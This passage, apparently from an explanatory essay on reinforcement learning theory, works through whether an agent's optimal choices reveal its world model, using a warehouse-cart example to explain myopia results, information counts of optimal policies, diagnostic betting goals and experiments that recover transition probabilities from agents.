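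| Dock | *slow* | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | *fast* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Hall | *slow* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shelf | *fast* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shelf | *slow* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the two-step task from the MONA example, the cart starts at Dock and must be at Shelf exactly two steps later. In the original warehouse, *slow* was the better first gear, by 0.72 to 0.33, because it led through Hall. In this warehouse, Hall is a poor place to reach Shelf from, and a cart already at Shelf usually stays there. Starting with *fast* now gives a chance of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60, and starting with *slow* gives 0.32.

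A cart that has only the card has no basis for choosing its first gear, even though its one-step record would be perfect in both warehouses. If it starts with *slow*, its failure rate is at least 0.47 in the new warehouse, and if it starts with *fast*, at least 0.54 in the original.

### When the observer knows more about the environment

Theorem 2 assumes the observer knows only the general conditions on the environment. Knowing more can change the result considerably, because an optimal agent always picks an action with the best available chance of success. For example, if the observer knows that at least one gear gets the cart from Dock to Shelf nine times in ten, then the gear the cart picks for "next, Shelf" must do so at least nine times in ten.

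Deterministic environments are the extreme case. Each action has one certain result, so the best available chance of reaching a given state next is either 1 or 0. If the observer knows that Shelf is reachable from Dock in one step, the chance is 1, and the gear the cart chooses always goes there. The observer therefore learns three transition probabilities from one choice, 1 for Shelf and 0 for Dock and Hall.

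In a deterministic environment, a myopic policy therefore works as an inverse model. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a forward model as one that predicts the next state from the current situation and an action, and an inverse model as one that predicts an action compatible with two given states. The cart's policy takes the current place and the desired next place and returns a gear that moves the cart from one to the other.

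An observer still cannot always rebuild the whole forward model from the cart's choices. If both gears lead from Dock to Shelf, the cart needs to choose only one, so the observer may not learn where the other leads. The observer must also know which places the cart can reach in one step, because its choice of gear for an unreachable place is meaningless. Two gears with fixed results can lead from Dock to at most two places, so at least one of the three is out of reach.

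In environments with chance, inverse models usually have a richer output, the probability that each action was responsible for a given transition. Hutter and Hansen (2022) ask in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* when such a model determines the forward model. Suppose an agent in the wide-gap world takes a and b equally often. When state 1 follows, action a was responsible with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Anyone who knows how often the agent takes each action can use this result to recover the ratio of the transition probabilities, 0.6 to 0.2, which is more than a myopic choice reveals.

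Even these ratios do not determine the probabilities. If a led to the three states with probabilities (0.675, 0.15, 0.175) and b with (0.225, 0.25, 0.525), all the ratios would be the same. The chance that a leads to state 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75 and still be consistent with these ratios. An exact inverse model therefore narrows that chance to a quarter of its possible range, whereas the choices of an optimal myopic agent leave nearly the whole range possible.

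Hutter and Hansen prove that a one-step inverse model, together with the agent's action frequencies, determines every transition probability only when each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as the environment has states. Most environments of interest have far more states than actions. If actions have no effect, the inverse model only reproduces the agent's action frequencies, whatever the dynamics. Richens and colleagues also use environments where actions have no effect in their proof.

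Adding information about two-step transitions usually helps a great deal. In grid worlds with 24 states and five actions, Hutter and Hansen recovered the transition probabilities from one-step and two-step inverse models. For any chosen number of steps, they also constructed an environment in which the inverse models up to that number do not determine the inverse model for one more step.

One-step competence may not require an agent to distinguish all the states. For example, a robot in a ring of six rooms can move one room clockwise, one room anticlockwise, or stay. If the rooms are labelled A, B, C, A, B, C in clockwise order, the robot can use the labels alone to work out how to reach any neighbouring room. From A, it goes clockwise to reach B and anticlockwise to reach C. It can therefore meet every achievable one-step goal even if it treats opposite rooms as the same place.

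Answering questions about two steps requires telling apart rooms that share a label. A robot that started in an A room and is in a C room two steps later may have moved clockwise twice, or moved anticlockwise once and stayed put once, so the labels alone are no longer enough to work out what it probably did first. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample to one-step inverse models and instead train a network to predict the first action on the way to a state several steps ahead.

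Looking further ahead does not always work either. If the robot in the ring had to change rooms at every step, questions about any fixed number of steps would still leave opposite rooms merged. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports this kind of failure in environments with periodic dynamics and proposes adding a forward model to the training to restore the guarantee.

### Myopic agents that have a model anyway

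Richens, Abel and colleagues summarize Theorem 2 of *General agents need world models* as showing that myopic agents "do not need to learn world models". An agent that acts this way may still have one, since a planner with the whole warehouse table in memory would make exactly the choices on the card.

A short-sighted agent might have a model for practical reasons. *Physical AI* notes that training one network as a forward model, an inverse model and a policy is attractive because each task supplies information useful for the others. Such a network might be tested only on one-step goals, even though it was also trained to predict what each action does. More one-step tests of the myopic kind would not help an evaluator decide whether it had learned to make those predictions. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish between things its goals never test. The evaluator would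 have to set either-or goals like the one that separates the wide-gap and narrow-gap worlds, look inside the network, or find out what its developers trained it to predict.

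## How much a policy for a single goal reveals

An optimal myopic agent's choices carry information because they show which action is better, though they put no bound on any transition probability. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated that an optimal policy for a single goal carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information when there are n states and m actions.

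Their goals are rewards instead of sequences of sub-goals. A reward function gives each state a fixed number, and the agent tries to maximize the total over a fixed number of steps, the long-run average, or the total over an endless future in which later rewards count for less. The result holds for every reward function except those that give all states the same number. A policy here assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

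Suppose the warehouse cart earns a point for every time step at Shelf and tries to maximize its long-run average. The best policy is *fast* at Dock and *slow* at Hall and Shelf, which keeps the cart at Shelf about 45% of the time. With three places and two gears, there are eight possible policies. An observer who knows nothing about the table, but learns that this policy is the best of the eight, gains 3 × log₂ 2 = 3 bits. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so three bits leave an eighth of it.

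### Why every policy has an equal share

Harwood and colleagues represent complete ignorance as a uniform distribution over all possible environments. Twelve free numbers describe a warehouse with three places and two gears, so each possible warehouse is a point in a twelve-dimensional space, and equal volumes of that space are equally likely. If each of the eight policies is uniquely best in an eighth of the volume, learning the best policy always gives 3 bits of information. The proof therefore has to show that the shares are equal and that ties take up no volume.

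To see why the shares are equal, suppose we swap the two rows for Dock in the original warehouse, so that *slow* does what *fast* did and *fast* does what *slow* did. A cart that uses *slow* everywhere now moves exactly as the best cart did before, so its policy is now the best one. The same swap pairs every warehouse where "*fast*, *slow*, *slow*" is best with one where "*slow*, *slow*, *slow*" is best. It preserves volume, as a reflection does, so the two policies have equal shares. Swaps at the other places extend this to all eight policies. The argument works for any goal whose value depends on the policy only through the resulting chances of moving between states. It does not cover goals that are defined by specific actions, such as the either-or goals that separated the wide-gap and narrow-gap worlds.

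Harwood and colleagues handle ties between two policies by treating the difference in their rewards as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is real analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve has no area. A single environment where the two policies earn different rewards rules out the first case. To build one, they pick a state where the policies choose different actions and make one policy's action there lead directly to the state with the highest reward. All other actions lead to a random state, so the policy that takes the chosen action earns more.

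### The horizon does not change the count

The formula n log₂ m does not depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If the cart's only goal is to be at Shelf on the next step, its best policy still carries 3 bits, provided it might start at any of the three places. If it always starts at Dock, only its choice of gear there affects its success, so the policy carries 1 bit. With two or more steps, the starting place no longer matters, because in almost every possible warehouse the cart has some chance of being anywhere by its second move.

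The horizon affects what the bits describe. For the one-step goal, the choice at Dock shows only whether *fast* or *slow* is more likely to lead to Shelf. For the long-run goal, the choice also reflects how easily the cart gets to Shelf from Hall, so it depends on several rows of the table. But by this measure, a cart that plans far ahead for one goal reveals no more about its environment than one that looks one step ahead.

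### Information without bounds

This result and the myopia theorem are both correct because they measure different things. The bits come from comparisons between gears. Each comparison rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities but doesn't usefully bound either probability.

Learning that *fast* is better does change the observer's best guess about the chance of getting from Dock to Shelf. Under the uniform distribution, the average chance is 0.33 with either gear. After the update, it is 0.47 for *fast* and 0.20 for *slow*. The updated guesses will be closer to the true chances on average over many warehouses, but not necessarily in any particular one.

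A longer horizon does not provide a guarantee either. Harwood and colleagues do not discuss this, but a simple construction shows it. For any policy and almost any odds for the next place, such as 98% for Dock and 1% each for Hall and Shelf, we can build a warehouse where every gear in every place has nearly those odds, but the gears the policy does not use are slightly less likely to lead to Shelf. The policy is then the best one for collecting points at Shelf over any number of steps. Since we can choose almost any odds, an optimal policy for this one goal puts no useful bound on any single transition probability. The same construction works for other rewards.

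The policy also carries few bits compared with what a world model needs. Each row of the warehouse table has two free numbers, and the possible pairs form a triangle with room for about fifty squares of side 0.1. Choosing one square takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so recording all six rows to within about 0.05 takes roughly 34 bits, while the policy supplies 3. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, an optimal policy for one goal carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters.

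### What more goals add

An observer who sees the cart's best choices for several goals learns more, though each additional myopic goal adds less.

| Goals for which the observer knows the best gear | Bits per place |
|---|---|
| "Next, Shelf" | 1 |
| "Next, Shelf" and "next, Hall" | 1.92 |
| All myopic goals | 2.58 |
| Multi-step goals that test the size of each probability | No upper limit |

Optimal policies for all myopic goals reveal which gear is more likely to lead to each of the three destinations. The same gear cannot be more likely to lead to all three, because each row of probabilities adds up to 1. That rules out two of the eight patterns. The remaining six are equally likely under the uniform distribution, so learning which one holds gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Goals that accept two destinations add no information, because the better gear for "Dock or Hall" is the worse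 gear for Shelf. The whole warehouse yields about 7.75 bits, which is the most that optimal myopic choices can reveal about it on average.

Multi-step goals can test how large a probability is. For example, the cart might have to bet on whether *fast* will take it from Dock to Shelf at most k times in N attempts, or more than k times. An optimal cart's choices for different values of k determine the probability to within about 1/N. With ten attempts for each transition, its choices give roughly the 34 bits calculated above. Each doubling of N adds about 12 bits, one for each free number in the table.

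However, long horizons and many goals are not always enough to reveal an agent's world model. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what an observer could learn from the optimal actions for every reward function of a given type, when the agent looks ahead indefinitely but discounts later rewards. The observer learns the least when rewards depend only on the state. One of Batra's examples uses two different environments, both with states 0 and 1 and actions a and b.

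| Chance that state 1 is next | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| From state 0, with a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| From state 0, with b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| From state 1, with a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| From state 1, with b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both environments, the best policy is to always take b if state 1 has the higher reward and always take a if state 0 does, so no reward that depends only on the state can distinguish the two environments. In any world with two states and two actions, switching which state has the higher reward reverses every choice, so the best policies for all rewards of this kind together give the same 2 bits of information as the best policy for one.

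Rewards that also depend on the action reveal more. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all of these rewards determine how much better each action is than the others. But if every transition has a nonzero probability, a family of environments with n(n − 1) dimensions is still consistent with those optimal actions. That is 6 of the 12 dimensions for a warehouse with three places and two gears, and 380 of the 1,900 in the larger example. If the rewards depend on the next state as well, the optimal actions determine every row exactly at any state with at least two actions. Like the either-or goals, these rewards can assign a value to a single outcome of a single action.

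### What the observer already knows

These figures depend on the observer's initial beliefs. The environment determines the best policy (ties aside), so learning the policy gives the observer exactly as much information about the environment as they lacked about the policy. Harwood and colleagues use this to show that the average gain is at most n log₂ m bits, whatever the initial beliefs, because there are only mⁿ possible policies. The gain reaches this maximum if relabelling the actions in any state would leave the observer's beliefs unchanged, meaning that they have no idea which action does what.

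Most observers know more than that. Someone assessing a car, for example, already expects the brake pedal to slow it down. If an observer is already 99% sure that *fast* is the better gear at Dock, learning the best gear gives them 0.08 bits on average instead of 1. If *slow* turns out to be better, they gain 6.6 bits. An observer with the whole table can calculate the best policy, so they learn nothing from seeing it.

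A few bits can still reveal a great deal to an observer who already knows most of the model. Suppose an observer has the warehouse table without its gear labels, so that each place has two rows and either could belong to *fast*. There are eight ways to restore the labels, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits. Each way makes a different policy best for spending time at Shelf, so learning the best policy determines all eighteen numbers. The same 3 bits would tell an observer without the table very little.

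To learn about the warehouse from a policy, the observer must also know that the policy is optimal. The rule "always *fast*" carries as much information as any other policy if the observer knows it is best for the cart's goal. If they find the same rule in a cart of unknown ability, they learn nothing about the warehouse, since someone may have picked the gears at random.

### Imperfect agents

The count applies only to optimal, deterministic policies without memory, in environments that the agent fully observes. Cifuentes has extended the many-goal theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state. Harwood and colleagues leave the corresponding extensions of their result to future work. They also leave open how much information a policy must carry if its performance is only within some δ of the best. Batra's results are also exact, and the approximate case is still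 open.

The simplest near-optimal case is easy to work out. Suppose the cart's goal is "next, Shelf", and its failure rate is at most δ from every place. Where the two gears are close enough that either is acceptable, the cart could choose by a coin toss, which carries no information. The least information that its choice at a place can carry is then equal to the share of possible warehouses in which only one gear is acceptable there. Under the uniform distribution, this is

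(4(1 − δ) − (1 − δ)²) / 3 bits

The result is 1 bit for a perfect cart, 0.93 bits at δ = 0.1, 0.81 at δ = 0.25 and 0.58 at δ = 0.5. So for one-step goals, small failures only slightly reduce what the observer learns. Longer goals are harder to analyse, because a cart can concentrate all its allowed error in one place and choose perfectly elsewhere.

Other work gives partial answers for longer goals. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) estimate how patients in intensive care respond to treatment for low blood pressure. They assume that doctors choose only near-optimal treatments and that the treatments they avoid are clearly worse. These assumptions limit the possible transition probabilities but still leave infinitely many solutions, so they combine the assumptions with recorded outcomes to produce a probability distribution over models.

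Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the minimum number of bits about the environment that a simplified model must keep for its value estimates to stay within a chosen error. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) adds that a policy calculated from such a model cannot carry more information about the environment than the model does. This limits how much the policy can carry, but an evaluator who wants to infer a model from good performance needs to know the least it must carry.

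### Reading an agent's values

An agent may also contain much more information than its choices reveal. Many agents learn by estimating Q-values, each of which is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state. The agent's choice of action shows only which Q-value is largest. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show how much more an observer can learn from the Q-values themselves.

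In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, exact Q-values for almost any single reward function are enough to recover every transition. Each state typically has its own value, so the Q-value of an action identifies the state it leads to. When outcomes involve chance, a Q-value averages over several possible next states, and one goal gives only one equation for the transition probabilities of each state and action. Letcher and colleagues prove that Q-values for n generic goals are then enough, where n is the number of states. In a simulated four-room building, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic. They needed four goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and twenty when the agent could be teleported.

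## Which tasks force an accurate world model

An evaluator can usually see only an agent's choices, not its Q-values. Those choices can still determine every number in the warehouse table if the agent chooses between the right alternatives. Richens and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1, the multi-step counterpart to their theorem on myopic goals. Their proof is a procedure in which the evaluator gives the agent a series of goals, records its first action for each, and uses those actions to estimate a transition probability with a known margin of error.

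### Betting on how often a gear will work

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely *fast* is to take the cart from Dock to Shelf. The true chance is 0.6, but the observer sees only which gear the cart picks. The observer therefore sets a goal that requires the cart to use *fast* at Dock ten times, with unlimited time to get back to Dock after each attempt. The cart's first action doesn't count as an attempt, but it determines which results achieve the goal. If the cart starts with *fast*, at most k of the ten attempts must lead to Shelf, and if it starts with *slow*, more than k must.

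The cart can always get back to Dock eventually, so its chance of winning either bet depends only on k and the 0.6. This table gives the chances for the middle values of k. The last column is the failure rate of a cart that picks the worse bet but does everything else perfectly.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Failure rate of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0.94 |
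| 4 | 0.166 | 0.834 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.95 |

A perfect cart bets on "more than k" up to k = 5 and switches to "at most k" at k = 6. Dividing the switch point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.6. This matches the true chance exactly only by luck, since any true chance between about 0.55 and 0.64 would lead to the same switch.

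An imperfect cart may switch early or late, but its failure rate limits how early or late. If that rate is 0.5 or lower, the cart can choose the worse bet only at k = 5 and k = 6. It therefore first chooses "at most" at k = 5, 6 or 7, which puts the estimate between 0.5 and 0.7. Even a cart with a failure rate of 0.9 has to switch between k = 4 and k = 8.

A wrong bet is less likely to win when there are more attempts. A cart that bets on "at most half" wins 37% of the time with ten attempts, but only about 3% of the time with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, even a cart held to a very low standard can't meet it by making that bet.

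### From the switch to an error bound

The general argument needs only two of the agent's choices. Let P be the transition probability, N the number of attempts, X the number that succeed, and k\* the first threshold at which the agent bets on "at most". At k\* the agent preferred "at most k\*", so that bet's chance of winning is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of the alternative. One threshold earlier it preferred "more than k\* − 1", which gives a similar condition in the other direction. The two chances add up to 1 at each threshold, so the conditions become

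P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

For a perfect agent the right-hand sides are one half, which makes k\* a median of X. As δ grows they shrink, and k\* can drift away from the middle of the distribution. Richens and colleagues limit the drift with the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, according to which a quantity has a chance of at most 1/(1 + t²) of being t or more standard deviations above its mean. The same limit applies below the mean. It follows that k\* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives

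error ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for using *fast* at Dock and one for the place that comes next. With the opening signal, N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. In terms of depth, the bound is

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is largest when P is 0.5, and an observer who knows nothing about P has to assume that value. The agent's choices guarantee something useful only when the bound is below 0.5, because a blind guess of 0.5 is never off by more than that.

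| Depth of goals | Bound at P = 0.5, failure rate 0.1 | Bound at P = 0.5, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | above 1 |
| 4 | 0.43 | above 1 |
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula first beats the blind guess at depth 4. The betting goals have odd depths, so the first useful one has depth 5, with two attempts and a bound of 0.37. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound does not match the blind guess until depth 21. Roughly nine times the depth makes up for the higher failure rate, and with any failure rate below 1, the observer can make the estimate as accurate as they like if the agent maintains that rate at great enough depth. For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues also derive a faster rate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

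If a transition never happens, or always does, the error is zero, because an agent with a failure rate below 1 never takes a bet that it cannot win. For rare transitions, however, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. If a transition happens one time in a hundred, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 give a bound of 0.015, so the estimate could be zero. The observer would need goals of depth 881 to bring the bound down to half the true probability.

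### What makes a goal diagnostic

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof requires far less, because it uses only one bet per threshold for each transition. With ten attempts and ten useful thresholds for each of the warehouse's twelve free numbers, 120 goals cover the whole table.

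The observer doesn't need to ask about all of them, because the bound depends only on the bets on either side of the switch. The observer can find a switch in at most four questions by halving the range of thresholds each time.

An agent therefore doesn't need breadth in the ordinary sense. The 120 goals are monotonous, since each requires the cart to use one gear in one place repeatedly and bet on the results. A household robot that can do a hundred different chores looks far more general, but its record may reveal less about its environment, because random actions would eventually complete the chores if they have no deadline and every mistake is reversible.

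The betting goals are diagnostic, meaning that the best choice depends on the size of a particular transition probability, partly because they isolate that probability from the others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a goal specific to a transition if the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability, and they use such goals to certify agents that are competent only in some places. In the warehouse, the probability is isolated because the agent has unlimited time to return to Dock. If each return had a deadline, the odds would also depend on what the gears do at Hall and Shelf, and the switch would no longer measure a single probability.

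Isolating one transition is not enough, however. The goal "start with *fast* and have Shelf next" depends on a single transition, and the best chance of achieving it is exactly 0.6. But a competent cart at Dock starts with *fast* whether that chance is 0.6 or 0.06, because it has no other way to succeed. The agent must also be able to bet that the transition won't happen, and the two bets must be close enough that the transition's probability determines which one it chooses.

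These goals are long but contain only one real decision, the opening bet, which the agent uses its knowledge of the environment to make. Cifuentes observes that after this first action the agent can move at random, since random movement eventually produces all the required attempts. The depth of these goals comes from repetition and doesn't require the agent to work out a route or coordinate one sub-goal with the next.

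### Goals with two alternatives

"At most six times out of ten" is short in English, but in the formal language of Richens and colleagues, a goal has to list each acceptable order of hits and misses as a separate alternative. The two bets together contain 1,024 alternatives for ten attempts and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. One might reasonably doubt that an agent with a good record on ordinary either-or tasks would also do well on such long goals.

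Cifuentes proves that two alternatives are enough. The agent bets on either r hits in a row or s misses in a row, and the observer varies r and s. If P is the chance of a hit, the two outcomes have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^s.

For *fast* from Dock to Shelf, the observer first offers a choice between betting on one hit and betting on one miss. The cart bets on the hit, so P is at least one half. The observer then offers ten hits, which have probability 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0060, against different numbers of misses. A perfect cart prefers five misses, with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.0102, to the ten hits, but prefers the ten hits to six misses, with probability 0.4⁶ = 0.0041. Both choices are right only if P is between about 0.588 and 0.618. That range is a third as wide as the one from the "at most k" bets, although neither method used more than ten attempts.

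The method is less precise for rare transitions. *Fast* leaves the cart at Dock with probability 0.1, and a perfect cart would rather bet on ten misses in a row than on a hit in one try. If ten is the longest run available, the observer learns only that P is at most about 0.165. This upper bound shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n is the length of the longest run, and Cifuentes shows that the error for all other probabilities shrinks at least as quickly.

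The log n / n rate also holds for imperfect agents if their failure rate is below one half, although their goals need to be about three times as deep. (Cifuentes says the limit of one half is for convenience in the proof.) If n rises from 100 to 10,000, log n / n falls by a factor of 50, while 1/√n, the rate of the general bound in Theorem 1, falls by a factor of 10. For almost perfect agents, the 1/n rate of Richens and colleagues is slightly faster than log n / n.

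Even a perfect agent usually loses two-way bets. When the cart chooses between ten hits and five misses, its best chance is about 1%, so an evaluator would need thousands of runs to confirm by trial that the agent's failure rate is low for this one goal. A perfect agent wins any "at most k" bet at least half the time. The simpler two-way bets therefore suit an evaluator who can observe the agent's first action and has another reason to believe the agent is competent.

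### Competence on average

Both results assume a limit on the agent's worst failure rate, but evaluators usually know only the average rate. Nayebi assumes only that the average is low over the "at most k" bets for all transitions and thresholds, and also allows the agent to randomize.

The argument depends on what a mistake costs. Let w be the chance that the agent takes the worse of two bets, and let m be the margin, the amount by which the better bet's chance of winning exceeds one half. If the agent plays perfectly after its bet, then

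failure rate = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

At k = 5 in the table of bets, the margin is 0.133, and an agent that always takes the worse bet has a failure rate of 0.42. A low average failure rate limits how many mistakes the agent can make on bets with large margins, because each one adds a lot to the average. It can't rule out mistakes on bets with margins close to zero, which add almost nothing. The number of these close bets grows only with the square root of N, while the total number of bets grows with N, so with enough attempts nearly all the bets have large margins.

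Nayebi estimates each transition probability from the number of thresholds at which the agent bets on "more than k", counting fractions if the agent randomizes. The error of these estimates, averaged over all transitions, is at most

t/√N + (average failure rate)/c + a term of order 1/N

where t and c depend on the margin that separates close bets from lopsided ones. If that margin is 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. Consider an agent with an average failure rate of 0.04. Leaving out the last term, the bound is about 0.30 with fifty attempts and 0.08 with five thousand. Under Theorem 1, an agent whose *worst* failure rate was 0.04 would already have a bound of 0.07 with fifty attempts.

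Further attempts shrink the first term but not the second. In Theorem 1, by contrast, extra depth could compensate for any failure rate below 1. An agent that fails 4% of the time on average may always fail on 4% of the bets, and those bets might all concern the same few transitions. Greater depth would not correct the estimates for them. The guarantee covers the average transition, so it is of little use to someone who depends on a particular one.

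Nayebi also points out that even perfect competence at these bets generally leaves open what a different action would have done on a past occasion. Suppose each gear takes the cart from some place to Shelf half the time and to Hall otherwise. The condition of the floor might decide the result, with both gears always doing equally well on the same floor. Or any floor that suits *fast* might defeat *slow*. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so a complete transition table predicts what each action will do but can't distinguish the cases. Yet if *fast* has just failed, *slow* would also have failed in the first case and would have succeeded in the second.

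### One step and a lottery

All the goals so far use repetition to give the observer a scale, because a single attempt can only succeed or fail, while a count of successes out of ten can be compared with four, five or six. One attempt is enough if the scale comes from somewhere else.

Nayebi estimates a transition probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the cart is at Dock and about to use *fast*. It can bet that Shelf comes next, or take a ticket in an independent lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect cart bets on Shelf against the six lotteries up to 0.55 and takes the ticket for the other four. The estimate is the share of lotteries it turned down, 6 out of 10. Nayebi calls these threshold bets, and each prediction can be a single step long.

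To see how mistakes affect the estimate, suppose a different cart behaves as though the chance were 0.8. It wrongly turns down the tickets at 0.65 and 0.75, which reduces its chance of winning by 0.05 and 0.15. A larger misjudgement would affect more lotteries and also cost more on each of them. The average loss therefore grows with the square of the error and is roughly half that square. Conversely, the squared error is at most about twice the average loss. With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that

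mean squared error ≤ 2 × (average failure rate) + 1/(4K²)

The last term comes from the gaps between lotteries. For a perfect agent, ten lotteries give an error of at most 0.05. A single lottery at even odds gives an error of at most 0.5, which is no better than a blind guess.

The bound is much weaker for agents that make mistakes, and an agent can score 97% on threshold bets with a rather poor model. The cart that behaves as though the chance were 0.8 fails only 2.8% of the time on average across these ten bets, but its estimate is off by 0.2. Ten lotteries guarantee a typical error of 0.1 or less only if the average failure rate is below 0.4%.

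Threshold bets also show that myopic goals conceal the probabilities because they compare actions only with one another. No myopic goal could distinguish the original warehouse from the altered one in which *fast* leads from Dock to Shelf with probability 0.105. Offering the cart a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.15 can distinguish them, because a perfect cart would bet on *fast* in the original warehouse and take the ticket in the altered one. The goal with the lottery is just as short as the myopic goals, but one of its options has known odds.

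Longer tasks may not help at all without a scale. In Nayebi's example, a hidden state works like a coin tossed once before the agent starts, with a chance r of heads that is greater than one half. The agent then sees heads at every step or tails at every step, whatever it does. Before it sees any result, it is offered fair bets on whether some event will happen over any number of future steps. The best answer is always the one that would be right for heads, whether r is 0.51 or 0.99, so even the best answers to fair bets of every length would not distinguish the two. Repetition worked in the warehouse because each attempt was a fresh trial, but here the coin is tossed only once.

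Nayebi suggests that threshold bets might suit the most advanced AI agents in open-ended settings, because the method requires no assumptions about how the environment develops. However, the evaluator must offer a separate set of bets for each situation and each prediction, and a good result for one prediction doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

### Reading a model back out of an agent

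Richens and colleagues tested whether recovery works in practice, using the random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. They used a procedure with runs of hits and misses, which is simpler than the "at most k" bets and much like the one Cifuentes later analysed.

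The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest depth of the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 300 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

At depth 10, twenty times as much training reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.066. Deeper questions halved the remaining error for the best-trained agents but barely helped the least-trained ones, whose error was still 0.155 at depth 300. Increasing the depth to 600 made no difference.

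The likely reason is that the deeper questions measured the agents' beliefs more finely, and the beliefs were wrong. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 500 random steps provide about five observations of each, and 2,000 steps provide about twenty. If each action has five equally likely results, sampling error alone would make each estimated probability wrong by about 0.07 on average after twenty observations, which is close to the 0.072 where the error levelled off. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent acts consistently with it, whether or not the model is right. The procedure recovers the true probabilities only to the extent that the agent is competent.

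The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which would make the bound in Theorem 1 useless. That is encouraging for evaluators who have only averages. But Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn explicit transition probabilities from random experience and calculate their choices from them. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model known to be there, not whether agents trained without a model have one. The theorem applies to such agents only if they are competent at the diagnostic goals, and this experiment provides no evidence that they would be. The agents that Lu and colleagues tested also planned with an explicit model.

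Some evidence comes from the value estimates of agents trained without a world model. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. They conclude that after long training these estimates form a world model. The evidence for a world model in the sense used here is weaker, because an estimate of future reward is a single number that averages over many possible outcomes, so sensible changes in it are compatible with many different sets of transition probabilities.

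Letcher and colleagues come closer to filling the gap because they recover the transitions themselves. Their method, P-learning, starts with a candidate model of the environment and adjusts it until the agent's Q-values are consistent, meaning that each action's Q-value equals its average reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the Q-values for only four goals gave an accurate model, even for variables that the rewards never directly depended on. Agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

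This is good evidence that training without a model can still produce one. However, the evidence comes from Q-values, and none of these experiments recovers a model from only the choices of an agent trained without one.

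## Checking whether the extraction theorems apply

Under an extraction theorem, an agent's choices determine the transition probabilities if the agent is competent enough and its environment is of the right kind. When a real agent doesn't meet one of these conditions, the theorem supports no conclusion about it, and the agent may still have a world model. For example, a chess program that searches ahead contains exact rules for what each move does to the board, but the theorems don't apply to it because it accepts only one goal.

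This table lists the conditions behind the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, with signs that a real agent or its environment breaks them.

| Condition | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|
| The failure rate stays below a bound on every diagnostic goal | The agent fails at some goals in every run |
| The agent doesn't randomize | The same question from the same starting point gets different first actions |
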